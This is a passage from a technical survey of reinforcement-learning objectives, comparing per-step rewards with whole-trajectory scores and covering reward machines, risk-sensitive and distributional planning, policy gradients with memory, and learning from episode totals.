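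p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q − 2pq.

No per-step reward can produce the product pq in this environment. The product makes the better action in one state depend on what the agent does in the other.

If nothing in the environment is random and the start is fixed, each deterministic policy produces a single trajectory. Alice can give each trajectory any score, so she can rank the policies in any order, provided that they produce different trajectories. For the four XOR policies, she can express all 24 strict rankings, compared with 8 under per-step rewards.

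Alice can also make F a concave function of the return G, the total that the agent earns in an episode. For example, F = √G makes the agent averse to risk, which a per-step reward couldn't do unless the state recorded past earnings. She can instead set F = 1 if G is at least 10 and 0 otherwise, which makes the agent maximise its chance of reaching 10. Abel and Ho mention recent work on a related goal, keeping the total within a given range.

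A function that always increases with the total cannot express XOR either, because it ranks single trajectories exactly as the total does. In one version of the model of Chatterji and colleagues, the probability of success is such a function. It equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the sum of hidden numbers, one from each step.

It ranks gambles differently. Suppose one step remains, and the agent can either add 1 for certain or take an even chance of adding 3 or subtracting 1.

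| Sum so far | Success rate, safe option | Success rate, gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

An agent that is far behind should take the risky option and one that is ahead should take the safe option, even though both add 1 on average. The best policy may therefore need to depend on the past, as Chatterji and colleagues point out. Their general model also allows features of the whole trajectory, so it can express XOR with the feature "the two actions differ".

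### Policies that no score can separate

Per-step rewards give the same value to any two policies with the same expected visits. Trajectory scores can give some of these policies different values. Suppose one agent tosses a coin to choose its action in X and then takes the opposite action in Y, while another tosses a fresh coin in each state. Both take each action half the time in each state, but under the XOR score the first agent's value is 1 and the second's is 1/2.

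If two policies produce the same distribution over trajectories, every trajectory score ranks them equally, so Alice still can't express a preference about what the agent would do in a state it never reaches.

She also can't express "you should always be able to return to the start" without knowing the transitions, because a trajectory shows only what the robot did, not what it could have done. Skalse and Abate note that two logics used in computer science differ in the same way. Linear temporal logic describes only what happens along a trajectory, whereas computation tree logic can also describe what could have happened.

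### A mixture scores the average

Suppose a patrol robot can go left all night or right all night, and Alice wants it to choose by coin toss so that burglars can't predict its route. If the two trajectories score a and b, the coin toss has an expected score of (a + b)/2, which is never higher than the larger of a and b. The best Alice can do is set a = b, which makes "always left", "always right" and the coin toss tie.

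Alice could instead treat ten nights as one episode and give a score of 1 if the robot goes left on exactly five of them. A robot that strictly alternates always scores 1, while one that tosses a coin each night does so with probability 252/1024, or about 25%. The longer episode lets her reward balance but not unpredictability, because unpredictability depends on the probabilities of the robot's choices, which a single trajectory doesn't show.

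The averaging argument also shows that a trajectory score cannot express a minimum success rate. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses once between trajectories A and B. Alice wants the agent to choose A at least half the time and doesn't care how much more often it does so. Since she prefers "always A" to "always B", A must have the higher score. But she is indifferent between "always A" and an even mixture, which requires A and B to have the same score.

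Random starts can bring the XOR problem back. Suppose a robot starts in the top or the bottom row of a grid with equal probability, and can move only left or right. Alice accepts "always left" (LL) and "always right" (RR), and rejects the policies that go left in one row and right in the other (LR and RL). No episode visits both rows, so each policy's value is the average of a score for its top-row trajectory and a score for its bottom-row trajectory. It follows that

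V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL)

under every trajectory score. If LL and RR are both optimal, so are LR and RL. For "always move in the same direction", this means that a score can make the robot keep to one direction within an episode, but can't make it use the same direction from one episode to the next.

Whether these failures matter depends on how much weight one gives the classical axioms for choosing between lotteries. Subramani and colleagues consider an environment with finitely many possible trajectories and assume that Alice judges policies only by the lotteries over trajectories they produce. If no trajectory score expresses her preferences, those preferences must violate continuity or independence. The minimum success rate violates independence. Alice is indifferent between getting A for certain and an even mixture of A and B. Independence requires her to remain indifferent when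 each option is mixed evenly with B, but the chances of A then fall to 50% and 25%, and she prefers the 50% chance.

Subramani and colleagues wonder whether there is much to gain from goals that trajectory scores can't express. When the goal is a minimum success rate, using a trajectory score instead often loses little, because an agent that maximises the probability of A will also meet the minimum if any policy can. It loses more when exceeding the minimum takes time or money that Alice would rather spend on something else. Unpredictable patrols are a stronger counterexample, because the randomness itself is useful.

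### When the state already records the history

Trajectory scores have no advantage over per-step rewards in a tree-shaped environment, where only one history leads to each state. The last state and action then identify the whole trajectory, so Alice can set the reward to F(τ) at the last step and 0 at every other step. With a discount factor γ and a last step numbered t, she sets the last reward to F(τ)/γᵗ instead, so the return is still F(τ).

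We can turn the XOR loop into a tree by splitting Y into two states, Y₁ reached by action 1 and Y₂ reached by action 2, and ending the episode after the second action. If action 2 in Y₁ and action 1 in Y₂ each earn a reward of 1, and all other steps earn 0, the returns are the same as the XOR score.

The split also changes which policies count as memoryless. The original environment has four deterministic memoryless policies, and the tree has eight, because the agent can now react to its own first action. Four of the eight are optimal. Alice would have to rewrite any list of acceptable policies she had made for the original environment. The limits on mixtures remain, because per-step rewards in a tree are another way to assign a score to each trajectory.

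Skalse and Abate's theorem on risk therefore doesn't hold in a tree, where a new per-step reward can make the return equal any function of the old return, including a concave one. Their objection that Alice would need to know the environment in detail is weaker when the state contains the history, as it does when a language model's state is all the text so far. Alice can then calculate the score from the final state without knowing anything else about the environment.

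The state rarely has to record everything. The first action is enough for the XOR score, and the total so far is enough for √G, since Alice can then give the increase in √G as the reward at each step.

### Seventeen ways to state a goal

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of stating a goal, which they call formalisms. They define a goal as a complete ranking of all memoryless policies, including stochastic ones, with ties allowed. Formalism X is at least as expressive as formalism Y if, in every finite environment, X can produce every ranking of policies that Y can. They determine whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms and show the results in a diagram, with more expressive formalisms higher up.

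Unlike earlier definitions, theirs lets Alice write a different objective for each environment and choose the discount, which Abel and colleagues treat as part of the environment. It therefore doesn't count "you should always be able to return to the start" as a failure of per-step rewards, because some reward expresses that requirement in each known environment.

The table describes eight of the formalisms. Its third column shows whether a trajectory score can produce every ranking that the formalism can. Its last column shows whether the formalism can rank 12 and 21 above 11 and 22 in the XOR loop.

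| Formalism | What ranks the policies | Covered by trajectory scores? | Expresses XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step rewards | Expected discounted return | Yes | No |
| Long-run average reward | Average reward per step over an endless trajectory | Yes | No |
| Reward machine | Expected discounted return, with rewards that may also depend on a finite memory | Yes | Yes |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a given statement is true of the trajectory | Yes | Yes |
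| Regularised rewards | Expected return plus a term that depends on how the policy spreads its choices over actions | No | No |
| Function of the expected return | f(expected return), for any function f | No | Yes |
| Trajectory score | Expected score | Yes | Yes |
| Function of the trajectory distribution | Any number that depends only on the probabilities of trajectories | No | Yes |

In the diagram, per-step rewards are below reward machines, which are below trajectory scores. Temporal logic and long-run average reward are also below trajectory scores, but neither is above per-step rewards. Functions of the trajectory distribution can express everything that the other seven formalisms can.

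Subramani and colleagues use XOR to show that reward machines and temporal logic can express a task that per-step rewards cannot. Their reward machine stores the agent's previous action and gives a reward of 1 whenever the action changes. With γ = 0.9, policies 12 and 21 each get a return of 9, while 11 and 22 get 0. Their temporal-logic formula requires action 2 to follow action 1 and action 1 to follow action 2. As written, it applies only to the first two actions, which is enough to distinguish 12 and 21 from 11 and 22.

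A function of the expected return can also express XOR, but it treats mixtures differently. Subramani and colleagues start the agent in X or Y with equal probability. The reward is −1 for action 1 in X and for action 2 in Y, and +1 for the other action in each state. At γ = 0.9, policies 12 and 21 have expected returns of −10 and 10, and the other two have 0. The absolute value of the expected return is therefore 10 for policies 12 and 21 and 0 for the other two.

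An agent that tosses a coin before each episode to choose between 12 and 21 performs the task correctly every time. But its expected return is 0, so it rates as low as 11 and 22 under this objective. It gets the maximum XOR score because that score is computed for each trajectory before averaging.

Five of the formalisms are mutually incomparable: long-run average reward, reward machines, temporal logic, regularised rewards and functions of the expected return. Each can express a ranking that none of the other four can. Some of the differences are easy to see:

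- Suppose an agent can stay in a state or leave it forever, and Alice considers any chance of leaving as bad as leaving at once. Under the statement "the agent never leaves", staying has a value of 1. Leaving with probability 0.001 at each step has a value of 0, because the agent is certain to leave eventually. With a per-step reward of 1 for staying and γ = 0.9, the two policies have values of 10 and about 9.9. Discounted rewards, with or without a reward machine, can't produce such a sudden drop.
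- A statement is either true or false of a trajectory. In an environment without randomness, temporal logic therefore can't put three deterministic policies in strict order, which per-step rewards often can.
- Long-run average reward ignores any finite stretch at the beginning. It can't distinguish a good route from a bad one if both end in the same place and the agent stays there.
- A regularised reward can penalise randomness so that "always A" and "always B" tie and both beat a mixture of the two. No trajectory score can do this, by the averaging argument.

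Some of the positive results are less useful than they look. Subramani and colleagues prove that functions of the return, applied before averaging, are as expressive as trajectory scores. They do this by giving each transition its own reward and making the discount factor so small that the return encodes the entire trajectory. For example, with γ = 0.1 and the digits 0 to 8 as rewards, transitions with rewards 3, 1 and 4 produce a return that begins 3.14. The function then decodes the trajectory and looks up its score. This requires unlimited precision and an arbitrarily complex function, and they say that trajectory scores are more expressive in many practical situations.

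They also prove that functions of the trajectory distribution are no more expressive than functions of the expected visits. This holds only for memoryless policies, because expected visits no longer determine the trajectory distribution when agents can use memory, as the two coin-tossing agents in the XOR loop show. Subramani and colleagues note that every negative result in their comparison carries over to history-based policies, but some positive results do not.

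### Expressive goals can be hard to optimise

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They suspect, but do not prove, that the formalisms at the top of their diagram and arbitrary functions of trajectories are intractable in general. They leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability to future work, and advise designers to learn several formalisms and choose one for each task.

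The trade-off is to be expected because per-step rewards let an algorithm work out the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Under an arbitrary trajectory score, a state's value can depend on everything that came before. With two actions and 30 steps, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, sequences of actions.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) raises this problem for agents that must maximise reward under cost constraints. Even writing down a history-based policy may be infeasible, because the number of reachable histories can grow exponentially with the horizon. The paper therefore looks for an algorithm that computes near-optimal action probabilities only for the history the agent has reached. To do this, it uses the combinations of future reward and cost that are achievable from each state.

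Other results concern whether an agent can learn a goal at all. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) study arbitrary scores on infinite trajectories, assuming that late steps matter little. Formally, for every margin ε there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that a learner can then find a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, from a finite number of samples. The proof reduces the goal to a reward problem with a finite horizon.

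A finite number of samples can still be very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted return meets the condition for ε = 0.01 with H = 66. With two actions available at each step, an arbitrary score with the same horizon could depend on which of 2⁶⁶, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, action sequences was taken. The theorem doesn't require the number of samples to grow slowly, so it leaves open whether learning is practical.

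*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that, for goals in linear temporal logic, such a guarantee is possible only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. "Reach the exit within ten steps" meets this condition, but "never leave this state" does not, because the agent may still leave after any number of steps.

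## Adding memory so that a whole-trajectory score can be optimised

A trajectory score can express tasks that per-step rewards cannot, but the agent may need memory to do them well. In the XOR task, the agent chooses both actions, so a memoryless policy can succeed every time by fixing a different action for each state. A memoryless policy can no longer succeed every time when chance decides which action is right.

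### Two routes to one junction

Suppose an agent reaches the same junction by route A or route B, each with probability 1/2, and then takes action a or action b. The score is 1 if the action matches the route and 0 otherwise.

A memoryless policy takes action a at the junction with some probability p, whichever way the agent came. Its expected score is

½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

Every memoryless policy therefore scores 1/2, while a history-based policy that matches the action to the route scores 1.

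Here too, per-step rewards cannot distinguish an agent that always matches the route from one that never does. Both take each action at the junction half the time. Their expected number of visits to each state-action pair is the same, so every per-step reward gives them the same value.

One bit of extra state solves both problems. We can split the junction into two states, "junction, came by A" and "junction, came by B", and give a reward of 1 for action a in the first and action b in the second. This reward equals the score. The policy of matching the route is now memoryless, because the current state includes the route. *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) is named for this kind of problem.

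### Reward machines

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a systematic way to add such memory. It has a finite set of machine states and reads events from the environment, such as "the agent took route A". For each machine state and event, a table gives the next machine state and a reward. This machine expresses the junction task:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
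|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Route A | A | 0 |
| Start | Route B | B | 0 |
| A | Action a at the junction | End | 1 |
| A | Action b at the junction | End | 0 |
| B | Action a at the junction | End | 0 |
| B | Action b at the junction | End | 1 |

If the coin sends the agent by route B, the machine moves from Start to B and gives a reward of 0. If the agent then takes action b, the machine gives a reward of 1. Any other event leaves the machine state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

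The machine and the environment combine into a larger environment, called the product, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a machine state. When the agent acts, the environment state changes with its usual probabilities, and the table determines the new machine state. The reward now depends only on the current transition between pairs, so it is an ordinary per-step reward. Standard learning methods apply, and some memoryless policy on the pairs is optimal.

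Adding memory enlarges the state space. The junction environment has five states (the start, the two routes, the junction and the end) and the machine has four, which makes 20 pairs of environment and machine states. The agent can reach only six of these pairs, one more than the original five states. Other tasks need far more memory. A machine that records which of ten rooms a robot has visited needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and on a grid of 100 squares that makes up to 102,400 pairs.

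A learner that knows the machine can offset some of this disadvantage. Suppose the agent arrives by route B, takes action b and receives 1. The environment would have moved in the same way if the machine had been in state A, and the table shows that the reward would have been 0. The learner can therefore update its estimates for both machine states after a single step. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* that these updates are equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on the product, so they keep its guarantee of reaching an optimal policy in the limit.

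### Learning the machine from experience

Often nobody can write the machine down in advance. A learner can start with a one-state machine and compare the machine's predictions with the rewards it receives. When the two disagree, the learner searches for the smallest machine that fits the trajectories that contradicted earlier machines.

This fails when rewards are noisy. The same events may give a reward of 0.95 one time and 1 the next, so either no machine fits the data or the fitted machine grows very large to reproduce the noise. Corazza and colleagues, who published a shorter version in 2022, let the machine output a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. Their learner is given a bound on how far a reward can stray from its mean and changes the machine only when a reward falls outside that bound. It first adjusts the means and adds machine states only if that fails. In the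 limit, it finds a machine with the correct expected rewards, provided that the noise never makes two unequal means indistinguishable. Those expected rewards are enough to find an optimal policy.

Corazza and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, with ten runs per method. In one, the agent had to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market, where prices varied. The new method reached the optimal policy faster than a method that repeated each surprising trajectory 20 times and averaged the rewards. An earlier method that ignored noise kept building larger machines until it ran out of time. In the other, a farming task, the averaging method got stuck because the same trajectory rarely occurred often enough. All three methods did equally well once the noise was removed.

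Ordinary reward machines also need someone to define the events. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) learns machines from data without a predefined list of events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces events with conditions on the raw state, such as "x is at least 2 and less than 3". Its algorithm can learn both the machine's structure and the numbers in the conditions.

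One test used an office on a 15-by-11 grid, where a robot had to visit two rooms in order and return to the start. Ordinary Q-learning and a neural network given the last 100 states both did poorly, while the new learner reached the best possible performance. In one version, where the user supplied the possible conditions, the learner found a machine that had one state fewer than the true one but gave the same rewards on every trajectory that could occur. In continuous environments, its policies were good but not optimal.

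The office task gave rewards of 1, 2 and 10 as the robot completed its three stages, so the rewards indicated which events mattered. A single score at the end would give the learner much less information.

### Tasks that involve counting

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. For example, no single machine can express "see A any number of times, then see B the same number of times". If an episode has at most H steps, though, a machine can count far enough with a number of states roughly proportional to H.

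In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) use a language designed for checking running systems against a specification. Its specifications can store and compare numbers. Suppose the agent must go to C if it has seen A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. A reward machine needs about M branches to count the sightings, but the length of the specification in this language does not depend on M. The learner still has to distinguish the counts. If the count has no limit, the product has infinitely many states and the usual guarantees for Q-learning with a table no longer apply.

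In their main experiment, the agent read a number N from 1 to 10, visited B and C, and then had to make N visits to D. The new method learned the task for every N. Counting automata, an earlier extension of reward machines, failed when N was above 3, but only because Donnelly and colleagues had defined them for numbers up to 3. The result shows that the new language is more convenient, but not that the older method is unable to handle all ten cases. For N up to 3, the fastest learner was a counting automaton that updated its estimates for many memory states at once.

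Another of their experiments is closer to the junction problem. An earlier system used the same specification to compute correct rewards, but did not show the agent the memory state on which those rewards depended. With N fixed at 1, it failed to learn the task reliably in 1,000 episodes. Agents that could see the memory state succeeded, even without extra rewards for intermediate progress.

### When the running total is enough

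When a score depends on the trajectory only through its return G, as √G does, the agent needs to remember only its total reward so far. If each of 30 steps gives a reward of 0 or 1, there are about a billion possible reward sequences but only 31 possible totals.

The junction task takes this form if route A gives a reward of 0 and route B gives 1, while action a adds 1 and action b adds 0. The score is 1 if the total is exactly 1. The running total at the junction is then the missing bit of memory.

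Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total the agent's stock. Without discounting, each reward is simply added to it. With a discount γ, the update is

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock comparable with future rewards. If γ is 1/2, a reward of 1 now is worth as much as a reward of 2 on the next step, so it enters the next step's stock as 2.

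The stock need not start at 0. Suppose each apple pays 1, and the score is minus the final stock's distance from 0. An agent that starts with a stock of −3 should collect three apples, and one that starts with −2 should collect two. Changing the starting stock therefore lets one trained agent pursue different targets. In the Atari game Pong, a single agent trained this way could obtain various requested scores.

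Once the state includes the stock, the per-step reward f(new stock) − f(old stock) expresses any function f of the undiscounted total. The increase in √G did this for the square root. In the apple example, each of the first three apples gives a reward of +1 and every further apple gives −1.

### Planning with the whole distribution of returns

Dynamic programming finds a good policy in a known environment by working backwards. The ordinary version stores the expected future return for each state and picks the action that maximises it. The distributional version of Ávila Pires and colleagues stores the probability of every future return for each pair of state and stock. It then picks the action whose distribution of stock plus future return is best by whatever measure Alice, the designer, chooses.

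Her measure must meet two conditions for this to work:

- **Indifference to mixtures.** If one plan is at least as good as another from every combination of state and stock, it must still be at least as good when chance picks the combination.
- **Indifference to the discount.** Multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference. This always holds without discounting.

When episodes have a maximum length, the method is then exact once it has worked back through that many steps. If either of the two conditions fails, there is an environment where choosing the action that looks best at each step gives a suboptimal policy.

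For endless discounted trajectories, Ávila Pires and colleagues add a third condition. Alice's measure must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the distribution of returns changes the measure by only a proportionately small amount. The error then shrinks at least as fast as γⁿ, where n is the number of rounds of planning.

The table shows, for several goals, where the method has a guarantee. The initial stock sets the target, so x is the final return minus the target.

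| Goal | Score | Limited length, no discount | Limited length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | Minus the distance from x to 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exceed the target | 1 if x is above 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the squared error small | −x² | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exceed the target by a margin c | 1 if x is above c, otherwise 0 | Yes | No | No |

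Multiplying x by γ can take x below a positive margin c but cannot take it across 0, so only the last goal loses its guarantee when episodes are limited and discounted.

Without continuity, planning can fail even in a simple problem. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait for no reward or take a reward of 1 and stop. The score is 1 if the discounted return is above 0, and 0 otherwise. Taking the reward after any finite delay gives a score of 1, so waiting one more step never seems to lower the score the agent can reach. A planner can therefore keep waiting forever and score 0. Whether the exact Lipschitz condition is necessary remains an open question.

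The method can also handle some goals that are not the average of any trajectory score. One is "any chance of a negative total is unacceptable", which scores a policy 1 if its total is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. No per-step reward on the enlarged state can express this goal, but distributional planning with the stock can optimise it when there is no discounting and episodes have limited length.

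Another common goal is to maximise the average return in the worst 10% of episodes. This measure violates indifference to mixtures, but Ávila Pires and colleagues, building on work by Bäuerle and Ott, replace it with one that does not. The planner tries different initial stocks and, for each, penalises only the amount by which the stock plus the return falls below 0. The best initial stock, together with its policy, solves the original problem.

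### What can be planned for without the running total

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which goals dynamic programming can optimise exactly if the state does not include the running total. They considered undiscounted episodes of fixed length and measures that change continuously with the distribution of returns. They proved that the only such measures are the expected return and the exponential ones,

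U(G) = (1/λ) × log E[exp(λG)],

or measures that rank policies in the same order. E stands for the expected value. A negative λ makes the agent averse to risk, a positive λ makes it seek risk, and as λ approaches 0 the measure approaches the expected return. Marthe and colleagues call these measures generalised means. Storing the whole distribution of future returns does not enlarge the class.

The proof starts from two properties that such a measure must have. The first is a form of independence, which together with continuity means that the measure ranks gambles by the expected value of some function f. The second is that adding the same amount c to every outcome must not reverse a preference, since the agent can't see what it has already earned.

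Because f(x + c) and f(x) must rank all gambles in the same way, one must be a rescaled and shifted version of the other:

f(x + c) = m × f(x) + k,

where m is positive and both m and k may depend on c. The only continuous functions that satisfy this for every c, apart from constants, are straight lines and exponentials.

The square root fails the second property because an agent with nothing prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, while one that already has 100 prefers the gamble. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent starts with 0 or 100, and the state doesn't record which. The best memoryless policy takes the sure 5 and has an expected score of 6.24, compared with 6.25 for an agent that remembers its starting amount. The loss is tiny here, but in the junction task it is half the achievable score. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of exact planning, but it doesn't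 determine the size of the loss for a particular goal.

The exponential measure has the second property, because past earnings don't affect the agent's choice. This explains how one can plan for exponential utility even though, by the theorem on risk, no per-step reward with a fixed discount expresses it. If a step pays r and the later rewards total G′, then

exp(λ(r + G′)) = exp(λr) × exp(λG′).

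The reward already earned multiplies the utility of every continuation by the same positive number, so it cannot change which continuation is best. Planning backwards needs only this property. It does not need the utility to be a sum. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the planning rule is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/λ) × log Σ P(s′) exp(λ × max Q(s′, a′)),

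where the sum covers the possible next states s′, P(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The ordinary rule would add the average of the next values. This one adds their exponential mean.

Discounting breaks the pattern because later gambles are scaled down as well as added to past earnings. Planning for exponential utility is still possible, but λ must change from step to step, so the best action may depend on the time step.

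Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the variance of a policy's return exactly, but it is not guaranteed in general to find the policy with the lowest variance. Marthe and colleagues note that adding the running total to the state avoids the restriction in their theorem, but makes the algorithms need much more computation in practice.

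### Learning from the whole score directly

Another approach needs neither a per-step reward nor a model of the environment. Suppose the numbers θ determine how likely the policy is to take each action, and let J(θ) be the expected score:

J(θ) = Σ P(τ) F(τ), summed over all trajectories τ.

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises the expected score fastest. The scores F(τ) do not depend on θ, so only the probabilities change. Since ∇P(τ) = P(τ) × ∇log P(τ),

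∇J = Σ P(τ) F(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[F(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the environment's probabilities and the policy's probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms disappear from the gradient because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

∇J = E[F(τ) × Σ ∇log π(aₜ)],

where the inner sum runs over all steps t and π(aₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The learner runs an episode, adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities and multiplies the sum by the score. Averaged over many episodes, the result is the true gradient. Actions that tend to occur in high-scoring episodes become more likely.

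The derivation works for any score, including XOR and the junction task. The policy may use any amount of memory, as long as the learner can compute the policy's action probabilities.

### The variance problem

The estimate for each action is multiplied by the whole score, including the effects of everything else that happened in the episode. Suppose an agent makes H independent choices between 0 and 1, each with probability 1/2, and its score is the number of times it chose 1. The policy has a separate parameter for each choice. A direct calculation shows how many episodes the learner must average before the standard error for one parameter is as small as the true gradient:

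| What multiplies the log-probability gradient | Episodes needed | With H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole score | H² + H − 1 | 10,099 |
| The whole score minus its average | H − 1 | 99 |
| Only the reward for that choice | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the average score, or any other constant, leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the expected value of ∇log P(τ) is 0. Subtracting the average removes much of the noise, but the score still includes the effects of the other 99 choices. The last row requires per-step rewards and knowing that one choice does not affect the rewards of the others.

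Subtracting a constant does not help if success is too rare to observe. If only one of the 2³⁰ possible action sequences scores 1 and the agent acts at random, it will succeed about once in a billion episodes. The score expresses the task and the gradient formula is correct, but the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

### When the policy has too little memory

The gradient can only improve a policy within the class that θ describes. In the junction task, a memoryless policy has the same expected score for every p, so the true gradient is always 0. Noise may make p drift, but the expected score stays at 1/2. If the policy has a separate probability of action a for each route, following the gradient raises that probability after route A and lowers it after route B, and the expected score approaches 1.

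With too little memory, the best available policy may be random. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions twice in the same state, and scores 1 if its choices differ and 0 otherwise. A memoryless policy that takes action 1 with probability p scores 2p(1 − p) on average. Both deterministic memoryless policies score 0, and gradient ascent leads to p = 1/2, which scores 1/2 on average. An agent that remembers its first action can always score 1 by taking the other action second.

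Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn what to remember. In their setting, the next observation and the reward may depend on the entire history. The agent has a finite set of memory states and updates its memory state using the previous one, its last action and the new observation. It then chooses an action based only on its memory state.

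The method treats each memory update as another random choice with its own probability. The derivation then works as before, except that each step contributes two gradients, one for the memory update and one for the action. Both are multiplied by the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. If the only reward is a score at the end, this sum equals the whole score at every step, so leaving out earlier rewards does not reduce the noise.

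In the junction task, suppose the agent sets a memory bit on the route and keeps it until the junction. Let u(A) and u(B) be the probabilities that the bit is 1 after each route, and let v(1) and v(0) be the probabilities of taking action a when the bit is 1 or 0. The expected score is

½ + ½ × [u(A) − u(B)] × [v(1) − v(0)].

The score reaches 1 when the bit records the route and the action follows the bit. If the bit does not depend on the route and the action does not depend on the bit, both brackets are 0 and the expected score is 1/2. Changing only the memory rule or only the action rule then leaves the expected score the same, so the gradient is 0. A small random change to both rules can move the learner away from this point, and if it moves in a bad direction, the gradient can correct it.

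Kar and colleagues prove that their method approaches points where the gradient is 0, which need not be the best policies. Their bound on the average squared size of the gradient scales roughly as H^3.5/√K, where H is the horizon and K is the number of episodes. Doubling the horizon therefore requires about 128 times as many episodes to keep the same bound, although typical performance may be far better than a bound of this kind guarantees.

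In five test environments, the method did better than two alternatives that had memories of similar size but learned them by prediction. Training memory on the score may help in tasks like the junction task, where the route does not help the agent predict what it will observe once it reaches the junction. A memory trained only to predict observations could therefore discard the route, which is the one fact the agent needs.

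## Learning by interaction when only the episode total is seen

Policy gradients work with any trajectory score, but they don't use the score's structure. If the score is the total of hidden per-step rewards, a learner can instead estimate those rewards from the totals and plan with the estimates.

### What the totals reveal

Take an episode of two steps with two actions at each step. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions at the first step, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards at the second. Without noise, the four possible episodes might have these totals:

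x₁ + y₁ = 3

x₁ + y₂ = 5

x₂ + y₁ = 2

x₂ + y₂ = 4

There are four equations and four unknowns, but the fourth equation follows from the others: add the second and third and subtract the first. The system has rank 3, which leaves one number free. Every solution has the form

x₁ = 1 + c, x₂ = c, y₁ = 2 − c, y₂ = 4 − c.

The learner can work out that action 1 is worth 1 more than action 2 at the first step, and that action 2 is worth 2 more than action 1 at the second. It can't work out how much of the total came from each step, because adding a constant to both actions' rewards at one step and subtracting it from both at the other leaves every total unchanged.

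As in the XOR loop, this constant doesn't affect how policies rank, so any rewards that fit all the totals will do.

The number of free constants depends on the environment. With one state, H steps and separate rewards for each step, there are H − 1. If the same two rewards apply at both steps of the example, there are none, because an agent that repeats an action gets twice that action's reward.

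Noise is a bigger problem. If each reward has independent noise with variance σ², the total over H steps has variance Hσ². Comparing two actions at one step by their episode totals then takes about H times as many episodes as comparing their rewards directly.

### Estimating the rewards and deciding what to try

Theorists usually measure a learner's performance by its regret. If the learner uses policy πₖ in episode k, and V\* is the value of the best policy, the regret after K episodes is

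Regret(K) = Σ [V\* − V(πₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

If total regret over K episodes grows in proportion to √K, the average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so the learner needs four times as many episodes to halve that average.

Efroni and colleagues assume that each state-action pair has the same mean reward at every step. After episode k, their learner counts its visits nₖ(s, a) to each pair and observes the total Gₖ. Each episode therefore gives one noisy linear equation, and the learner picks the rewards r that minimise

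Σₖ [Σ nₖ(s, a) r(s, a) − Gₖ]² + λ Σ r(s, a)²,

where λ is a positive number. The second term selects one solution when the totals leave several. In the two-step example, a very small λ gives c = 1.25, the solution with the smallest sum of squared rewards.

A learner that always follows its current estimates may never retry an action it has underestimated. One remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to each policy's estimated value that grows with the uncertainty in that value. The bonus depends on which combinations of visits the learner has seen. If the learner has often seen the first three episodes in the example, the bonus for the fourth is small even if the learner has never tried it, because the first three totals determine the fourth.

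When the learner knows the transition probabilities, this method has regret of order SAH√K, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (All bounds here ignore logarithmic factors.) But the bonus is not a sum over steps, so dynamic programming can't find the policy with the highest optimistic value. Finding it belongs to a class of problems that is NP-hard in general.

The other remedy is Thompson sampling. The learner adds random noise to its reward estimates, with more noise where it has less evidence, and plans as if the noisy estimates were the true rewards. This requires only ordinary planning, but the regret bound rises to (SA)^1.5 H√K.

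If the transitions are also unknown, the learner estimates them from experience and adds a bonus of about H/√n to the reward of any state-action pair it has tried n times. It can still fit the rewards the same way, because the regression uses actual visits instead of expected visits, which would depend on the unknown transitions. The regret is of order S²A^1.5 H^1.5 √K, provided SA is at least H.

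### Rewards that change from episode to episode

*Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption that rewards come from a fixed distribution. An adversary may choose a different loss (negative reward) function for every episode, and regret compares the learner with the single policy that would have done best over all episodes.

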